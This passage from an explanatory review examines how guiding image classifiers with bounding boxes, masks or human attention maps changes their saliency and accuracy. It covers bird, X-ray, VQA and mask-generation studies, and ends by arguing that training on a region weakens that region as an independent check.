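The two terms push the model toward different maps. Suppose a 4×4-pixel picture has a 2×2 box, and one pixel in the box shows a dog's face. Every salient pixel has a value of 1.

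| Salient pixels | IoU | $L_{\text{fill}}$ | Share inside box |
|---|---|---|---|
| The face | 0.25 | 0.19 | 1 |
| The whole box | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The whole box and one background pixel | 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.80 |

$L_{\text{fill}}$ is lower for the last map than for the first, although only the last one includes background outside the box. It keeps pushing up every pixel in the box that is below the maximum, whether or not the pixel is useful. The share is $a/(a+b)$, where $a$ is the total saliency inside the box and $b$ the total outside. It increases at a rate of $b/(a+b)^2$ as saliency is added to a pixel inside the box. This rate is the same for every pixel in the box and falls to zero once there is no saliency outside, so the share doesn't push the network to spread its saliency over the corners.

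Rao and colleagues checked this with the object outlines available for some VOC test pictures. For every network and layer they tried, a larger share of the saliency inside the box fell on the object itself after training with $L_{\text{share}}$ than with $L_{\text{fill}}$.

### Enlarged boxes and few annotations

The main experiments used PASCAL VOC and COCO, with networks pretrained on ImageNet. Guidance worked best on B-cos networks, which are built so that their output breaks down into contributions from individual pixels. With boxes on only 1% of the VOC training images (25 images), the share of saliency inside the box rose by up to 23 points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3. Boxes on 10% of the images worked about as well as boxes on all of them.

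Inexact boundaries, one of the problems RES was designed to handle, did little harm with the right loss. Rao and colleagues enlarged the training boxes by 10%, 25% and 50% but scored the networks against the original boxes. Results with $L_{\text{share}}$ hardly changed, while results with $L_{\text{fill}}$ got much worse. This decline follows almost directly from the enlarged target, because if each side of a box grows by 50%, its area becomes 2.25 times the original, and a map that fills it perfectly has an IoU of only 0.44 with the original box.

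Accuracy usually fell as saliency moved into the boxes. Rao and colleagues point out that the test pictures had the same kinds of background as the training pictures, so a network that ignored context lost useful evidence. Some networks improved on both measures, one by 7.2 points in the share of saliency inside the box and 1.4 points in F1.

These experiments show that boxes can move saliency with little effort. No network was trained with boxes in the wrong place, so it is still unknown whether the position of the box matters for accuracy.

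### Birds on the wrong background

Another of their experiments comes closer to that control. In the training pictures of Waterbirds-100, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water. The test pictures also include landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. Rao and colleagues trained some networks to name the bird, rewarding saliency inside the bird's box, and others to name the background, rewarding saliency outside it. They used boxes for 1% of the training pictures.

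Since bird and background always match in training, both tasks have the same training labels, and only the region differs. On a mismatched test picture, an answer that is wrong about the background is right about the bird. The published accuracies therefore convert to a single scale, the percentage of mismatched pictures on which the answer agrees with the bird. These are the results for $L_{\text{share}}$:

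| Network and guided layer | Test pictures | No guidance | Guided inside box | Guided outside box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, input | Waterbird on land | 43.4 | 56.1 | 37.2 |
| B-cos, input | Landbird on water | 37.2 | 40.4 | 29.8 |
| ResNet-50, last | Waterbird on land | 53.7 | 60.7 | 43.5 |
| ResNet-50, last | Landbird on water | 39.6 | 56.1 | 40.6 |
| ResNet-50, input | Waterbird on land | 53.7 | 47.9 | 47.6 |
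| ResNet-50, input | Landbird on water | 39.6 | 42.4 | 49.3 |

Guidance moved the B-cos network's answers towards the bird when applied inside the box and towards the background when applied outside it. A general side effect of adding a penalty couldn't move answers in both directions, so the content of the region mattered. The same holds for an ordinary ResNet-50 guided at its last layer, where the two regions produced answers 16 to 17 points apart.

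With guidance at the input pixels of the ResNet-50, the region made no difference for waterbirds. For landbirds the effect was in the wrong direction, although the result for guidance outside the box varied by about 7 points between runs. A correct region is of little use if the saliency map used to train the network is poor, and Rao and colleagues describe the pixel-level maps of ordinary networks as noisy and possibly difficult to optimise.

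After guidance with the bird's bounding box, the B-cos network still often used the water as a shortcut, classifying about 60% of the pictures of landbirds on water as waterbirds.

### X-rays with a reversed shortcut

Viviano and colleagues tested masks on harder data. In one task, networks had to detect an enlarged heart. In the training data, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital's collection and 10% from another's, and in the test data the proportions were reversed. The other task was to detect pneumonia, and the shortcut was whether the X-ray had passed through the patient from front to back or back to front.

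Besides the two gradient penalties, they tried their own method, ActDiff. It copies each picture, shuffles the pixels outside the mask, and penalises differences between the network's internal features for the copy and the original. As a simpler control, they trained the network on the shuffled copies alone. The table gives averages over ten training runs. AUC (short for AUROC) measures how well a network ranks sick patients above healthy ones, and IoU measures the overlap between the mask and the pixels that vanilla gradients mark as most salient.

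| Training | Heart, AUC | Heart, IoU | Pneumonia, AUC | Pneumonia, IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ross and colleagues' penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |

On the pneumonia task, ActDiff raised AUC the most, but its IoU fell slightly. GradMask had the highest IoU, but its AUC was no better than chance. Shuffled copies gave the best AUC on the heart task without moving the saliency towards the mask, though their results varied more between runs.

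An AUC of 0.20 is worse than guessing because the network relies on a shortcut whose link to the label is reversed in the test data. The AUC could rise to 0.50 if the network just stopped using the shortcut, without learning anything about pneumonia. GradMask's gain is therefore weak evidence that the boxes trained the network to use the region they mark. Without the reversal, GradMask performed about as well as ordinary training on both tasks, but ActDiff's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.63 on hearts and from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia.

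The heart task provides little evidence about anatomical regions, because its mask was a circle that excluded only the edges of the picture. The pneumonia boxes were more specific, but the direction of the X-ray also changes how the lungs look. A network could therefore use the direction as a shortcut by relying on pixels inside the boxes, and none of the masks would prevent this. Viviano and colleagues give confounders inside the mask as a possible explanation for their results. Better saliency and better generalisation did occur together in an artificial task, where the shortcut was a small box well away from the crosses that the network had to count.

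They also chose each method's settings using validation pictures with the same reversed shortcut as the test pictures. A developer who doesn't know about the shortcut has no such pictures. Rao and colleagues avoided this in the bird experiment by validating only on pictures in which the bird matched its background.

### Random regions work too

Neither team trained networks on arbitrary regions, but Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did so for networks that answer questions about pictures, in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*. They examined two methods, HINT and SCR, which train a network to be more sensitive to the parts of a picture that matter to people. HINT takes these parts from the VQA-HAT maps, which people made by sharpening blurred pictures, and SCR takes them from written explanations.

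Both methods had improved accuracy on VQA-CPv2, a dataset whose common answers differ between training and testing. For example, "no" is more frequent than "yes" in the training data and less frequent in the test data. Shrestha and colleagues retrained each method with inverted importance scores, with fixed random scores, and with random scores that changed on every pass through the data. They also used VQAv2, where the common answers are the same in training and testing. The table gives accuracy in percent on unseen questions, averaged over five runs.

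| Region used in training | VQA-CPv2, HINT | VQA-CPv2, SCR | VQAv2, HINT | VQAv2, SCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1 | 40.1 | 64.4 | 64.4 |
| Human | 48.2 | 49.1 | 61.3 | 61.3 |
| Inverted | 48.0 | 49.2 | 60.3 | 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 48.1 | 49.1 | 59.5 | 61.4 |
| Random, changing | 48.1 | 49.2 | 59.4 | 61.5 |

The choice of region changed accuracy on VQA-CPv2 by at most 0.2 points, while using any region at all raised it by 8 to 9 points. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra term makes the network rely less on which answers were common in training. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84.0% to between 69.6% and 75.9%. They then replaced the region with a term that pushes the scores of all answers towards zero. This term reached 48.9% accuracy when applied to only 1% of the training data.

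The paper's breakdown by question type suggests that the region had some effect. On "other" questions, whose answer is neither yes or no nor a number, SCR scored 48.0% with human regions and 45.1% with fixed random regions. On yes-or-no questions, it scored 70.3% with human regions and 74.7% with random ones. These differences cancel out in the overall score. Yes-or-no questions gain most from forgetting common answers, so they are poorly suited to showing the benefit of a correct region. The paper gives no significance test for this breakdown, and with HINT the difference on "other" questions was only 0.6 points.

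The training also did little to make networks rely on the regions people use. Training HINT with human maps raised the rank correlation between its sensitivities and the human scores only from 0.01 to 0.10. In 70% of HINT's correct answers, the part of the picture that most affected the answer was not among the three most relevant parts. The experiment therefore shows that the gains from this kind of guidance don't come from following human regions, but a network that did follow them might still benefit.

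*Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) offers a reason for the poor results. These networks receive features that a detector extracts from the picture, and the features often differ from what the picture shows. If the detector mistakes an umbrella for a kite, directing the network to the right place won't help it answer a question about the umbrella. Reich and Schultz report that the methods can be much more effective when training and testing account for these errors.

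HINT learned from measured regions, so measuring people doesn't guarantee a useful training signal. Comparing HINT with SCR doesn't show whether measured regions are better than annotation-derived ones, because the two methods also use different losses. A fair comparison would train the same network with the same loss on ClickMe maps and on bounding boxes for the same pictures. It should also include ClickMe maps swapped between pictures, because these keep the usual size and central position of a human map, which random scores don't.

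### Masks from a program

*From Attribution to Action* (Hong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared several sources of masks for ordinary image classifiers. One was the segmentation model SAM, which divided up the picture without using any information about the task. Another was the brightness of each pixel, a softer version of the intensity threshold. The paper's own method, ALIGN, trains a second network to produce the masks. The table shows percentage accuracy on four collections of photographs with the same five classes.

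| Mask used in training | VOC2007 | LabelMe | Caltech101 | SUN09 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.61 | 80.31 | 99.95 | 81.76 |
| SAM | 85.51 | 77.66 | 99.80 | 79.70 |
| Brightness | 86.90 | 78.79 | 99.86 | 80.13 |
| ALIGN | 86.91 | 80.23 | 99.98 | 82.54 |

Compared with training without guidance, SAM masks lowered accuracy on all four collections and brightness masks lowered it on three, although Hong and colleagues write that both improve performance. Brightness masks did better than SAM masks every time, even though brightness has no particular connection with birds or cars. This suggests that a bad segmentation is worse than an almost arbitrary mask. Hong and colleagues report that SAM often marked irrelevant areas, fragments or almost nothing.

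SAM's and ALIGN's masks were also tested on already trained classifiers by blurring everything outside the masks. An ordinary classifier scored 85.35% on VOC2007 without blurring, 80.00% with SAM's masks and 85.92% with ALIGN's. Blurring outside SAM's masks therefore removed some of the information the classifier needed, while ALIGN's masks kept it.

That is what ALIGN trains its masks to do. If $f_y$ is the classifier's probability for the correct label and $M$ is the mask, the main part of the mask's loss is

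$$\big(f_y(x \odot M) - f_y(x \odot (1 - M)) - 1\big)^2,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the picture by the mask pixel by pixel. The loss is lowest when the classifier is certain from the marked area and finds nothing in the rest. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow, the mask should mark the snow, and the next round of training then rewards the classifier for looking there. Further terms keep the mask small and smooth, but none involves a person. ALIGN's good results therefore support training with areas that classifiers find useful, which are not necessarily human explanation regions.

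ALIGN was more accurate than ordinary training in 8 of 12 tests on datasets that the classifier had not seen in training. After training on LabelMe, its accuracy on Caltech101 was 96.6%, against 90.0% for ordinary training. After training on SUN09, ALIGN was less accurate, at 65.8% against 73.4%.

### Why the region stops being a check

A high overlap score is informative about an ordinary network because the network was not trained to produce overlap. Suppose that 70% of sound networks and 10% of shortcut networks score highly. If half of all networks are sound, a high score raises the probability that a network is sound to 88%. If developers instead train every network on the region, and 95% of sound networks and 80% of shortcut networks score highly as a result, a high score raises the probability only to 54%.

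Because the added term depends on the map, a network can lower it by using different evidence, or it can take a shortcut and improve its score by changing the map while deciding much as before, as Heo and colleagues' altered networks did. Belharbi and colleagues scored expression classifiers against the same maps of facial movements they had used in training, so the higher scores mainly showed that the training had worked. The brain MRI study avoided this problem because its added term never used the tumour outlines.

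A good score on new pictures shows that the network has learned to produce maps that fit the region in general, but not that the maps match its decisions, so the score still isn't independent of the training. Using a different saliency method helps more. In Viviano and colleagues' pneumonia task, GradMask raised IoU from 0.10 to 0.17 when they measured it with vanilla gradients, which are close to what GradMask penalises. When they measured it by covering parts of the picture and recording the change in output, IoU was 0.08 with and without GradMask.

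A second region is only partly independent if it overlaps the first. A measured map of a dog's face lies inside the dog's box, so training that moves saliency into the box will probably raise the score for the face too. Dividing the saliency on the face by the saliency in the box removes this effect, and $L_{\text{share}}$ doesn't reward that ratio. Testing on the mismatched birds avoids the problem because it shows which evidence determines the answer without using a saliency map.
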